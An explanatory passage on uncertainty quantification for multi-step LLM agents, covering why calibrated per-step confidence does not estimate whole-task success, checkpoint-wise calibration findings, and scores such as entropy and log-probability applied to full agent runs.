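An agent takes many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and a user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to estimate this. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and each is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 0.9, so the confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. All ten steps are right in only 35% of runs if the errors are independent, but in 90% if the errors always occur in the same runs.

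Lin and colleagues measure calibration at several checkpoints along a run. They tested four models on tasks with up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, suppose an agent always states a confidence of 0.7 and succeeds in 80% of the runs that reach an early checkpoint but 60% of those that reach a late one. The calibration error is 0.1 at each checkpoint, but the pooled error can be 0.

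Other work applies the older scores to whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a pilot of log-probability, entropy and stated confidence on simulated customer service in retail and telecoms. The pilot used the large open model Kimi-K2.5 because small models that run on local hardware performed too poorly on these tasks. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) uses token entropy combined over the whole run as a baseline for methods that model how uncertainty spreads from one step to the next. Its tests require models that reveal their complete reasoning and token probabilities.
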